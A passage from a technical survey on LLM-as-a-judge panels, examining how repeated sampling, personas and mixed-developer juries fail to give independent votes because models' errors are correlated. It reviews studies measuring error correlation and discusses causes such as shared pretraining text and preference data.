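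*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) likewise finds that voting helps on easy questions and is neutral or harmful on hard ones. Because it sorts questions by how often the model gets them right, this pattern is close to what the binomial formula requires. The finding supports the view that repeated calls behave like independent draws, but a developer can't use it to identify the hard questions in advance.

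Calling the same judge repeatedly can still improve its results. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) measured how well judges rank replies by whether they follow instructions. Taking a vote across repeated verdicts from one judge improved the rankings, but the benefit levelled off after seven samples.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) reports a much larger gain. Judges scored four replies to each question from 1 to 10 and succeeded only if the best reply scored higher than the other three. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 71.7% of questions with one call per reply and on 81.5% with scores averaged over eight calls. Even at a temperature of zero, averaging eight calls added 4.6 percentage points, because the model's output still varied slightly between runs.

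Much of that gain may come from breaking ties. Lail and Markham, who work for the company Composo AI, counted a tie as a failure, and ties fell from 20.4% of questions with one call to 4.5% with eight. Their figures imply that the judge preferred a wrong reply outright on 7.9% of questions with one call and 14.0% with eight. If every tie had been between the best reply and one other, settling ties by coin flip would have given success rates of about 82% with one call and 84% with eight. Lail and Markham describe the benefit as "noise control, not new judgment". Averaging is useful when a judge gives coarse scores, but these results give little reason to expect the same gain when the judge simply picks a winner.

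### Changing the prompt, persona or weights

A developer can try to get more varied votes from one model by changing its prompt. The probability of a correct verdict on each item can differ between prompts, so a new prompt can in principle correct an error that more samples from the old one would only repeat. In practice, the results depend on what the new prompt tells the judge to do.

Personas are a popular way to vary instructions. *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) gave three models 31 personas each, including a postcolonial critic and a taxi driver, and asked which of two stories was more like a third. On each model, a majority vote of the personas beat the average persona by about three to five points, with the gain levelling off as personas were added. Some of that gain may come from ordinary sampling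 variation.

The personas' errors remained correlated. The average error correlation was 0.39 among the 18 personas with a professional or analytical approach to texts and 0.46 among the 13 lay personas. The formula for effective votes gives about 2.4 votes for the first group and 2.0 for the second. Combining all 93 verdicts from the three models gave an accuracy of 75.8%, only 1.3 points higher than combining the 31 personas' verdicts from the best single model.

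Personas can also add variety by making a judge less accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), the accuracy of the best judge, Qwen3-14B, varied by less than a tenth of a point across six personas when it had to give a quick verdict. Personas changed the accuracy of weaker judges more, but did not improve it. A lenient persona lowered one weaker judge's accuracy by 10 points because the judge began accepting wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. A strict persona lowered another's by 12 points when it could reason at length, because the extra reasoning led it to abandon correct verdicts.

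*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) found that varying the prompts lowered scores on competition mathematics. Sampling at a temperature of 1 already produced enough variety there, since wrong answers were scattered across many numbers and seldom outvoted the right one. A judge choosing between two replies can't benefit in this way, because there is only one wrong verdict and all its errors count toward it.

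The strongest evidence for varied prompts comes from checking mathematical proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that smaller models often repeated a proof's faulty reasoning or silently filled its gaps. They used another AI system to search for instructions to prevent these mistakes. One of the resulting prompts was an instruction to try repairing the proof and reject it if it needed repairs. One model identified 137 of 140 known errors using twelve such prompts together, compared with 108 using only the strictest prompt.

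Prompts designed to find errors also rejected too many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore searched for a second set of prompts, and accepted a proof only if at least eight of twelve calls approved it. This raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on correct and incorrect proofs, by up to about nine points. Running one prompt twelve times did not raise it as much.

So a model's bias on an item depends on the prompt as well as the model's weights. With a different prompt, a model may find an error that it usually misses under a general instruction. But the search for better prompts and the tuning of the voting threshold both relied on proofs that human experts had already graded. The improvement therefore came partly from human judgments, not just from counting more votes by the same model.

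Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights. The resulting near-copy can be right on items the original gets wrong, but only if the extra training changes its answers to those items. If the new data are unrelated to a mistake the original makes, both judges will probably make it.

### Followers, newspapers and opinion leaders

Ludwig Wittgenstein describes this kind of repetition in the *Philosophical Investigations*, where he imagines someone buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure that its report is true. With a second copy, the reader can find a smudge or a missing page in the first, but not a mistake by the reporter.

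Alvin Goldman gave a more precise version in 2001, in a paper on how a layperson should choose between experts. He considered a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose X accepts a hypothesis H, and someone then learns that Y accepts it too. Y is a non-discriminating reflector of X if

$$P(Y \text{ accepts } H \mid X \text{ accepts } H,\ H \text{ true}) = P(Y \text{ accepts } H \mid X \text{ accepts } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

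Y's agreement with X adds support for X's view only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. By Bayes' rule, learning that Y agrees multiplies the odds that X is right by the first probability divided by the second. A completely devoted follower always agrees with X, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change, however many such followers there are.

If a model always gives the same answer to the same item, a second run adds no information. A second random sample adds a little. Suppose the three items in the table are equally common, and H is equally likely to be true or false on each. If the first sample accepts H, the second will accept it with probability 0.70 if H is true and 0.55 if H is false. A second acceptance therefore multiplies the odds on H by about 1.27, compared with 1.5 for the first.

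The extra support from repeated samples comes from learning how the model usually answers a given item. Once we know this, another sample is equally likely to accept H whether H is true or false. That makes it what Goldman calls a non-discriminating reflector, even though it never saw the earlier verdicts.

Some philosophers think Goldman's argument proves less about human followers than it seems to. In a 1994 paper on opinion leaders, Estlund argued that influence between voters need not destroy independence, because the jury theorem requires statistical independence, not causal independence. For example, a voter might adopt a leader's opinion 70% of the time when it is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, this voter is right 70% of the time whether the leader is right or wrong. So once the correct answer is fixed, the leader's vote gives no information about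 the voter's, even though the leader influenced it.

In later work on belief dependence, Jennifer Lackey argued that people who rely on someone else's word can still add support of their own, for example by checking whether the source is reliable and staying alert for reasons to doubt it.

These replies work for followers who have some independent judgment. Estlund's voter rejects most of the leader's mistakes, which takes some ability to recognise them. A copy has no such separate ability, because it applies the same weights to the same item. It departs from the first verdict only by chance, and on a misleading item it does so less than half the time.

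Another problem is that copies are dependent even though they don't influence each other. Estlund addressed the opposite case, showing that voters can influence each other and remain independent.

Running a model five times doesn't produce five separate endorsements of it. A developer who selects a judge for its good record has some evidence that it is reliable, but the developer made that choice only once. By contrast, a defender of counting followers might argue that many people's separate decisions to trust the same leader are evidence that the leader is reliable.

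Lackey's reply is stronger for near-copies with different instructions. A judge told to repair a proof may notice a gap that the same model missed when told only to grade it. The repairing judge's verdict can therefore add support even though the weights are identical. Researchers have to measure how much it adds, because a model given a new persona or a reworded prompt may repeat its original mistakes.

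*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a decision model called Jev in two formats, one asking for a choice and the other for a score. On a sample of 84 items that Jev got wrong with high confidence in the first format, it gave the same answer in the second every time. The study did not count this agreement as corroboration, since both answers came from one model.

### Counting one model five times

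Double counting matters most when copies share a panel with other judges. Suppose four people and five identical model judges vote on which of two replies is better. The five copies always vote together and make up a majority of the nine, so the four people have no effect on the result.

Suppose also that the model and each of the four people are right 72% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The nine-vote panel is then right 72% of the time, the same as the model alone. If the model had one vote instead of five, the majority would be right 86% of the time. The model's four extra votes therefore remove the whole benefit of consulting the people.

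The harm is greatest when all the people disagree with the model, which would happen on about 8% of items. The people would be right in 94% of those cases, but the panel would still follow the model. Someone who saw only the five-to-four result might also take it for a close decision among nine judges, when it was four independent opinions against one.

Sampling the copies at a higher temperature only partly restores the people's influence. If one of the five samples dissents, all four people must side with it to change the verdict. The developer could avoid this by combining the five samples into a single verdict with one vote, which would keep any reduction in random variation that the extra samples provide.

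In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, Karge (2026) proposes a system in which each judge learns from feedback how accurate it is and votes only if it is confident enough in its reliability. This would not solve the problem with identical judges, because the same feedback would give them identical records, and under the same threshold either all five would vote or none would.

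## Measured error correlation between developers' models

A developer can avoid counting one model several times by taking each judge from a different company. Models from different companies have different weights, so they can be right about different items. The less their mistakes overlap, the more often this happens. Researchers have measured the overlap in surveys of hundreds of models and in panels of up to 32 judges.

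### The case for mixed panels

Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) made an early case for mixed panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. At the time, developers who wanted a model judge usually chose GPT-4. Verga and colleagues, who worked at Cohere, replaced it with three smaller models: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each model judged on its own, and the researchers combined the results by voting or averaging.

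In five of the six tests, a judge saw a question, a model's answer and a reference answer, and decided whether the model's answer was correct. Human annotators also judged the model's answers. The researchers used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each judge agreed with the annotators, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. In the sixth test, they ranked models by the judges' scores and compared the result with a ranking based on public votes.

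| Test | GPT-4 | Best member of the panel | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (kappa) | 0.627 | 0.749 (Haiku) | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA (kappa) | 0.841 | 0.902 (Command R) | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA, one search (kappa) | 0.830 | 0.873 (Haiku) | 0.867 |
| HotpotQA, several searches (kappa) | not reported | 0.886 (Command R) | 0.871 |
| Bamboogle (kappa) | not reported | 0.898 (Haiku) | 0.896 |
| Chatbot Arena ranking (correlation) | 0.817 | 0.883 (Haiku and GPT-3.5) | 0.917 |

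This study gives a separate result for every judge, although Kohli writes that it compared panels with the average individual judge. Its main claim is that a panel beats a single large judge. The panel beat GPT-4 in all four tests that included both. It beat all of its own members in three of six tests and came close to the best of them in the other three. It also cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

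GPT-4 scored poorly partly because of its prompt. On Natural Questions, adding an instruction not to overthink raised its kappa from 0.627 to 0.725. Verga and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 had been using its own knowledge when it only needed to compare the answer with the reference. The panel scored 0.699 with the new prompt and 0.763 with the original, which was still the best result.

These results gave developers in 2024 a good reason to prefer three cheap judges to one expensive one. They are weaker evidence that the three judges made independent errors, because the study did not measure this. A judge given the correct answer needs little knowledge of its own, so it probably has fewer chances to share a false belief with other judges than one that has to decide unaided which of two replies is better.

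### Three measures of shared mistakes

Researchers who want to know whether models fail together need a measure that sets aside the agreement of models that are both right.

One such measure is the error correlation, written φ when it comes from data. For two judges with different error rates, q₁ and q₂, the earlier formula becomes

$$\varphi = \frac{P(\text{both wrong}) - q_1 q_2}{\sqrt{q_1(1-q_1)\,q_2(1-q_2)}}$$

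It depends on whether the judges are wrong on the same items, but not on which wrong answers they give.

Another measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer on the items both got wrong. If a question has k options and each model picks a wrong one at random, their answers match with probability 1/(k−1). This measure does not capture how often the models are wrong together. It is also useless for choices between two replies, because two wrong judges always give the same answer.

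Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine both kinds of information in a chance-adjusted similarity:

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here c_obs is the observed agreement. A language model gives each option a probability, and c_obs is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The other term, c_exp, is the agreement to expect from two independent models that are as accurate as these:

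$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2)\cdot \text{mean}\left(\frac{1}{k-1}\right)$$

In this formula, a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option. The first term covers agreement on right answers, and the second covers chance agreement on wrong ones. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree.

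The measures can give very different impressions of the same pair of models. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 four-option questions and get 300 wrong.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 90 | 200 |
| Same wrong answer on those questions | 54 | 120 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Error correlation φ | 0 | 0.52 |
| Chance-adjusted similarity | 0.05 | 0.42 |

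In both pairs, the two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both models fail. But the first pair fails together only as often as expected by chance, while the second pair fails together more than twice that often.

When equally accurate judges choose between two options and give definite answers, the chance-adjusted similarity equals φ. This makes φ the natural measure for votes on which of two replies is better. With more options, it also matters whether judges who are wrong choose the same wrong option.

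The chance levels for the other two measures assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, which is rarely true. If two models independently picked among three wrong options with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, they would match 46% of the time, not 33%. Some of the agreement in these measures therefore reflects how people wrote the questions.

### Surveys of hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of more than 350 models. Two of its datasets came from public leaderboards that record how models answer multiple-choice questions, one run by the AI company Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

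| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance for every pair on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on HELM. A pair could reach 60% agreement on this measure with an error correlation of zero, as in the example above. These figures therefore show that models that fail together tend to fail in the same way, but not how often they fail together.

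Kim and colleagues then used a regression to find which pairs of models match most. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the matching rate by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing an architecture (the basic design of the network) raised it by 7.6. On HELM, sharing a developer raised it by only 2.2 points.

Accuracy had a separate effect, which was largest on HELM. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would match 13.5 points more often there than two average models, compared with 5 points more often on Hugging Face. This complicates assembling a panel, because the strongest models from different companies are the obvious candidates. The features in the regression explained only 34% to 61% of the variation.

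Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. The figure was 97% for two of Meta's Llama models, one of which extended a closely related model to handle images.

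In the third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and a model's error was the difference between its rating and a human rating. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the regression estimates a correlation of about 0.65 between these errors. This probably overstates how far the models share mistakes, because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating. Anything odd about that rating appears as an error in both.

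Goel and colleagues studied 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to others in its group. They compared only models from different developers, so that near-copies would not inflate the result. The trend held on both benchmarks they used and within the separate subjects each benchmark covers. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty does not seem to account for the trend.

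Another possible explanation is that the answer keys contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) compared 37 models on MMLU-Pro, one of the two benchmarks Goel and colleagues used. Every pair gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. All 37 models were wrong on 160 of the more than 12,000 questions. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same answer and the key marked it wrong. On six of those seven, the official answer was mistaken or the question had more than one correct answer.

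Bradley regards such questions as exceptional, but even a few can distort the measured correlation between very accurate judges. On a test with two options per question where 3% of the official answers are wrong, two judges who both answer one of those faulty questions correctly are both marked wrong. If the judges' real mistakes are independent, the faulty questions raise φ from zero to about 0.005 when each judge's real error rate is 40%, but to 0.33 when it is 5%, because they then make up a large part of the recorded errors.

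This problem is unlikely to explain much of the trend that Goel and colleagues found, because many of their models still made many real mistakes. Two well-known models, for example, scored 41% and 51% on questions from MMLU-Pro. The problem is more serious for tests on which judges score above 90%.

### Nine judges from seven model families

Kohli measured φ for an actual panel of nine judges: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Most of these models came out in 2025. They judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judges decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they choose the better of two explanations for what happened in a short story. For these three datasets, the correct label is the one that most of 100 human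 annotators chose. In the fourth, RewardBench, they choose the better of two replies to a prompt, which is the task closest to supplying AI feedback.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation φ | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Effective votes (of nine) | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
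| Predicted accuracy if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The bottom row comes from a simulation that drew each judge's vote on each item separately, using that judge's record on items with the same correct label and similar disagreement among human annotators. On MNLI, the real panel's accuracy was 22 percentage points below the simulated panel's 94%. The simulated accuracy is higher than the 87% that Condorcet's formula gives for nine independent judges with 68% accuracy, because MNLI has three labels and wrong votes can split between two of them.

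The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by a negligible 0.2 points. But Kohli identified the best member using the same labelled items, which a developer without labels could not do. For that developer, the average judge is a fairer comparison. Its accuracy on MNLI was 67.5%, about 4.5 points below the panel's. That gain from voting is far smaller than independent errors would have allowed, but still worth having.

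Some items are harder for everyone, which alone would make errors coincide. To measure this effect, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent. The shuffled errors had an average correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the real data, so difficulty for people explains little of the correlation. But some items that people find easy may still mislead models, and the shuffling would not detect this, so the common cause may still be a feature of the items that affects models in particular.

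#### What agreement among the nine was worth

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of these unanimous verdicts were wrong. Kohli estimates that about 0.02% would be wrong if the judges erred independently. Readers can check this estimate using the judges' individual error rates, which range from 28% to 36%.

Multiplying the nine accuracies gives 0.029, so independent judges would all be right on 2.9% of items. Multiplying the nine error rates gives 0.00004, so they would all be wrong on 0.004%. If there were only one wrong label, a unanimous verdict would therefore be wrong about 0.14% of the time. With two wrong labels, judges who all err may still disagree. If each chose between the wrong labels at random, all nine would agree in 1 of 256 such cases, and the error rate on unanimous verdicts would fall to about 0.0005%.

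The correct benchmark thus depends on how the judges' errors are split among the wrong labels, and Kohli's figure lies within the possible range. The conclusion holds anywhere in that range, because the observed error rate is more than 60 times the upper limit. This calculation assumes that a judge's accuracy is the same on every item. In Kohli's simulation, which lets accuracy vary with human disagreement, unanimous verdicts are also almost always right.

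Kohli also reports accuracy by how evenly the votes were divided. On 889 of the 1,000 items, the judges used at most two of the three labels:

| Division of the votes | Items | Panel right | Predicted if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 319 | 91% | 100% |
| 8–1 | 178 | 79% | 99.9% |
| 7–2 | 132 | 63% | 99% |
| 6–3 | 144 | 65% | 94% |
| 5–4 | 116 | 47% | 72% |

Agreement is still useful evidence, because the panel was right much more often when it was unanimous than when it was divided. Its accuracy fell to 79% with just one dissenting vote. The table also helps distinguish between kinds of dependence. In case B, where the members of the hypothetical panel sometimes all copied one verdict, an eight-to-one vote was more reliable than a unanimous one. In Kohli's panel, unanimous votes were more reliable, which fits better with items that mislead most judges, as in cases A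 and C.

Some of these apparent errors may be due to doubtful labels. On 51 items, none of the nine judges chose the official label, but on 22 of those, fewer than half of the human annotators had chosen it. Kohli therefore repeated the analysis on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. The panel had 2.67 effective votes on these, which implies an average correlation of about 0.30. Doubtful labels may therefore explain some of the correlation on MNLI, but most of it remains when the labels are clear. The RewardBench results need more caution, because the judges were so accurate there that a few wrong labels could raise φ considerably.

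#### Families, prompts and reasoning

Errors were only slightly more correlated between judges from the same company than between judges from different ones. On MNLI, φ was 0.437 for the two OpenAI models and 0.435 for the two Meta models, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.389. With only two same-company pairs, this is a weak test of how much a shared developer adds to the correlation. The variation among cross-company pairs is more informative, with φ ranging from 0.16 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout to 0.59 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

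Keeping only the most accurate judge from each company reduced the panel to seven judges and 1.93 effective votes. Sets of seven from the same pool averaged 2.09. The best judges tended to fail on the same items, so choosing for accuracy cancelled out any gain from dropping the second OpenAI and Meta models.

The number of effective votes barely changed, staying between 2.15 and 2.18, when Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels or made the judges' answers more random. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46, reduced the number of effective votes to 1.94 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%. Kohli's explanation, that shared reasoning amplifies shared errors, is plausible, but Kohli did not examine the reasoning itself and tested only one task, which people usually do by intuition.

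### Larger and newer panels

Other studies have since calculated φ and the number of effective votes for different sets of judges. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) tested the largest panel, 32 models from ten developers.

| Study | Judges | Task | Average φ | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | Sentence pairs and short stories | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
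| Kohli | 9 | Choosing the better reply (RewardBench) | 0.44 | 2.0 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | Sentence pairs and short stories | 0.43–0.49 | 2.0–2.2 |
| Li and colleagues | 32 | Toxicity of online comments | 0.58 | 1.7 |

Li and colleagues report only effective votes, so the correlations shown here are calculated from those votes with the formula in use since Kohli's study. On the sentence pairs and stories, their panel had more than three times as many judges as Kohli's but slightly fewer effective votes. The higher correlation lowers the maximum number of effective votes, which is about two when φ is 0.49.

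Including several models from each developer does not fully explain the higher correlation. Only 42 of the 496 pairs in the larger panel share a developer. Even if all 42 had made identical errors on MNLI, the other pairs would still have averaged about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies in Kohli's panel. The newer judges were also no more accurate on MNLI, averaging 66.0%. Both studies used the same MNLI prompt wording and drew their items in the same way, so the comparison is fairly close. Still, two panels are too few to establish that developers' models are becoming more alike over time.

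With the human majority as the standard, the majority vote of the 32 judges was wrong on 31% of the MNLI items, 13.5% of the SNLI items and 7% of the AlphaNLI items. Chance in the selection of judges matters much less in a panel this large, so these figures are rough estimates of the share of misleading items. The vote beat the average judge by 2.4 to 5.3 points, but beat the best judge only on SNLI. All 32 judges were wrong on 38 MNLI items, 8 SNLI items and 4 AlphaNLI items.

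Requiring every judge to come from a different developer made little difference. Li and colleagues drew thousands of nine-judge panels from their pool, some at random and others with at most one judge per developer. They compared the panels on a different scale, which measures how much the judges differ in the way they depart from the full range of human answers. With every judge from a different developer, the typical score rose from 4.51 to 4.62 on SNLI and from 4.47 to 4.58 on AlphaNLI, and it did not change on MNLI.

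*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation among ten open-weight judges. Their average φ was 0.21 on 1,133 pairs of replies from RewardBench, which gives 3.5 effective votes. Kohli found more than twice that correlation on items from the same benchmark. The difference could come from the choice of models, since stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes, or from wrong labels, which inflate φ most for the most accurate judges. On UltraFeedback, a second set of replies, the ten judges had 3.4 effective votes.

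In the same study, two judges that started from the same Qwen model and differed only in the random seed used in further training had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Many pairs from rival companies in Kohli's panel had higher correlations than these near-copies, although the judges and items were not the same.

*SynthAVE* (2026) reports on 21 judge configurations that checked labels for products sold online. The average φ between their errors was 0.36, which is equivalent to 2.6 effective votes. The developer mattered more than in Kohli's panel, with an average φ of 0.53 for configurations from the same model family and 0.34 for those from different families. The panel was more accurate than every judge in it, so voting can be useful even when, as here, most of the votes add little.

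Across these studies, a mixed panel is usually worth between two and four uncorrelated votes, at least on tasks where judges pick from a short list of labels. Judges from the same family tend to be more correlated than judges from different families, by 0.05 to 0.19. But even the correlation between different families limits how much adding judges can help. At the 0.34 reported in *SynthAVE*, an unlimited panel would have fewer than three effective votes.

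The evidence also differs in age. Verga and colleagues used models that their developers had replaced by 2025, and the surveys by Kim and by Goel mostly cover models from 2024 or earlier. Only Li and colleagues tested a broad range of models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6. Their panel predates the flagship models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in September 2026, so it is not known whether those models share the same errors.

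### Moral and social judgments

Almost all of these measurements concern questions of fact, logic or language. Developers also use model judges to decide whether a reply is harmful, fair or respectful. Companies train their models to follow different policies on these matters, so their models might disagree more about values than about facts.

The closest direct test gives the opposite result. In the toxicity task, Li and colleagues asked 32 judges whether each of 1,000 online comments was toxic, then compared their verdicts with the majority of at least 50 people per comment. The judges had only 1.7 effective votes, fewer than on any other task. However, the researchers chose equal numbers of comments from five levels of toxicity, so people were divided on many of them. If most models apply a stricter or looser standard than the public, they will depart from the majority on the same borderline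 comments. The correlation would then reflect a shared standard rather than a shared failure to understand the comments, though a larger panel would not help in either case.

Some evidence also points to real differences between companies' models. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) applies a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into several kinds, or foundations, such as loyalty. Models from different providers gave these foundations systematically different weights when judging moral dilemmas. But compared with a representative sample of American adults, most of the models put more weight on the foundations that the theory associates with liberals and less on those it associates with conservatives. The more capable models from each major provider departed further from the human average. The author calls the findings preliminary because they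 rest on small numbers of questions and responses and a single survey of people.

When a panel rates replies on moral grounds, models from different providers can balance one another if they lean in different directions, which copies of a single model cannot do. If all the models lean the same way, the panel will too. The study did not measure φ, and doing so would require a moral standard for counting the models' answers as right or wrong. An average taken from American adults shows how far models differ from those adults, but the jury argument depends on how far they differ from the correct answer.

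## Why separately developed models make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies make correlated errors even though the companies train their models separately. Flawed answer keys explain only part of the correlation. Shared training data may cause it, but this is less certain, and it is even less certain that training on different data would remove it.

### Independent programmers who failed together

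Software engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. To make a safety-critical system more reliable, they could have separate teams write programs to the same specification, run them all and follow the majority. This approach, called multi-version programming, would help most if the teams' mistakes were independent, an assumption that John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

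Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities independently write 27 programs. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 test cases. They then ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 130 expected if the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates. On two of the 1,255 inputs, eight programs failed together.

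Knight and Leveson later examined the faults with Susan Brilliant. Some programmers had made the same logical mistake in a difficult part of the problem. Others had made different mistakes in different parts of their code, but their programs still failed on the same unusual inputs.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation for such results in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on input x. If two teams work independently, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

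$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the rate of joint failure that independence would predict. The second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose each program has a 10% chance of failing on any input in the hardest 1% and never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000. Two programs fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate that independence would predict, even though the teams never communicated. The common-cause model of misleading items has the same structure.

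In this model, an input's difficulty depends on who writes the programs. Most teams' programs may fail on an input because the problem is hard, or because the teams all learned from textbooks that leave out the same special case. The formula covers both cases but doesn't distinguish between them.

### Items that are hard for any system

Some items may be so ambiguous or complicated that most models would get them wrong whatever their training. How hard people found the items explained little of the correlation in Kohli's study, but items may still be hard for models in ways that people don't notice.

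An experiment by Bradley suggests one way separately developed models could make the same mistakes. He took nine reading questions with three options each, removed the passages they were about, and put each question to GPT-4o 1,200 times with the options in random order. On three of the nine, the model picked the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time. When he removed the questions too, the model still strongly favoured certain options, though not always the same ones as before. The wording of an answer can therefore affect which answer a model picks, regardless of the question. If other models favour the same wording, they will make the same mistake.

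Models can all miss a question without sharing a misconception. On the 160 questions that all 37 of Bradley's models missed, the share choosing the most popular wrong answer was spread roughly evenly from 23%, about what random guessing would produce, to 100%. Models apparently make many different mistakes on some questions, while other questions have one especially attractive wrong answer or an error in the answer key. This difference disappears when judges choose between two replies, because there is only one wrong choice.

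### Overlapping training text

Language models first learn from pretraining text, much of which developers take from the public web. If a false claim is common there, several models can learn it without any contact between their developers. The most direct way to test whether shared text causes shared errors would be to train models from scratch on texts that overlap to different degrees, keep everything else the same, and measure the correlation between their errors. This would be extremely expensive at the scale of commercial models. Companies also publish too little about their data for outsiders to measure the overlap between existing models.

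There is better evidence that pretraining in general affects a judge. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They recorded how each model ranked possible answers to 54 variations on prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships lower. When one developer trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data, the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

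Christian and colleagues found the same difference between the Llama and Gemma models before any preference training. When they trained new reward models on both, using identical data and settings, the difference was repeatable and "surprisingly durable". Pretraining can therefore leave a judge with a bias that preference training does not fully remove.

By the same reasoning, two judges that picked up the same bias in pretraining might both keep it. However, the experiment compared whole base models, which differ in design and size as well as training text, and it measured values rather than mistakes. It supports the view that pretraining affects verdicts, but it does not show how much of the error correlation comes from overlapping web text.

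### Shared preference data and rating vendors

After pretraining, developers may train their models on the same public datasets of instructions and preferences. If the raters who contributed to a dataset favoured confident answers over correct ones, every model trained on it could learn to do the same. Companies that don't share data may still hire raters through the same vendors or give them similar guidelines, and so train their models to a similar standard.

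Goel and colleagues found some indirect evidence that training models to follow instructions contributes to shared mistakes. More accurate models make more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained this way. The result doesn't show which part of that training is responsible. In the work on reward models, the Llama and Gemma versions still differed after training on the same preference data, so sharing that data does not make judges identical.

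Shared vendors and guidelines are a plausible cause, but there is little public evidence because companies seldom disclose whom they hire or what they tell raters to reward. To isolate this cause, a researcher could train some copies of a base model on labels from different vendors and others on labels from a single vendor, then compare the two groups' errors.

### Training on another model's answers

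Developers also train models on text written by other models, and researchers have studied the effects experimentally. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours a student model trained on the judge's answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a student model on each set of answers. The three larger models then judged contests between the students. The researchers ran the experiment with two student models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, starting from versions without any instruction training.

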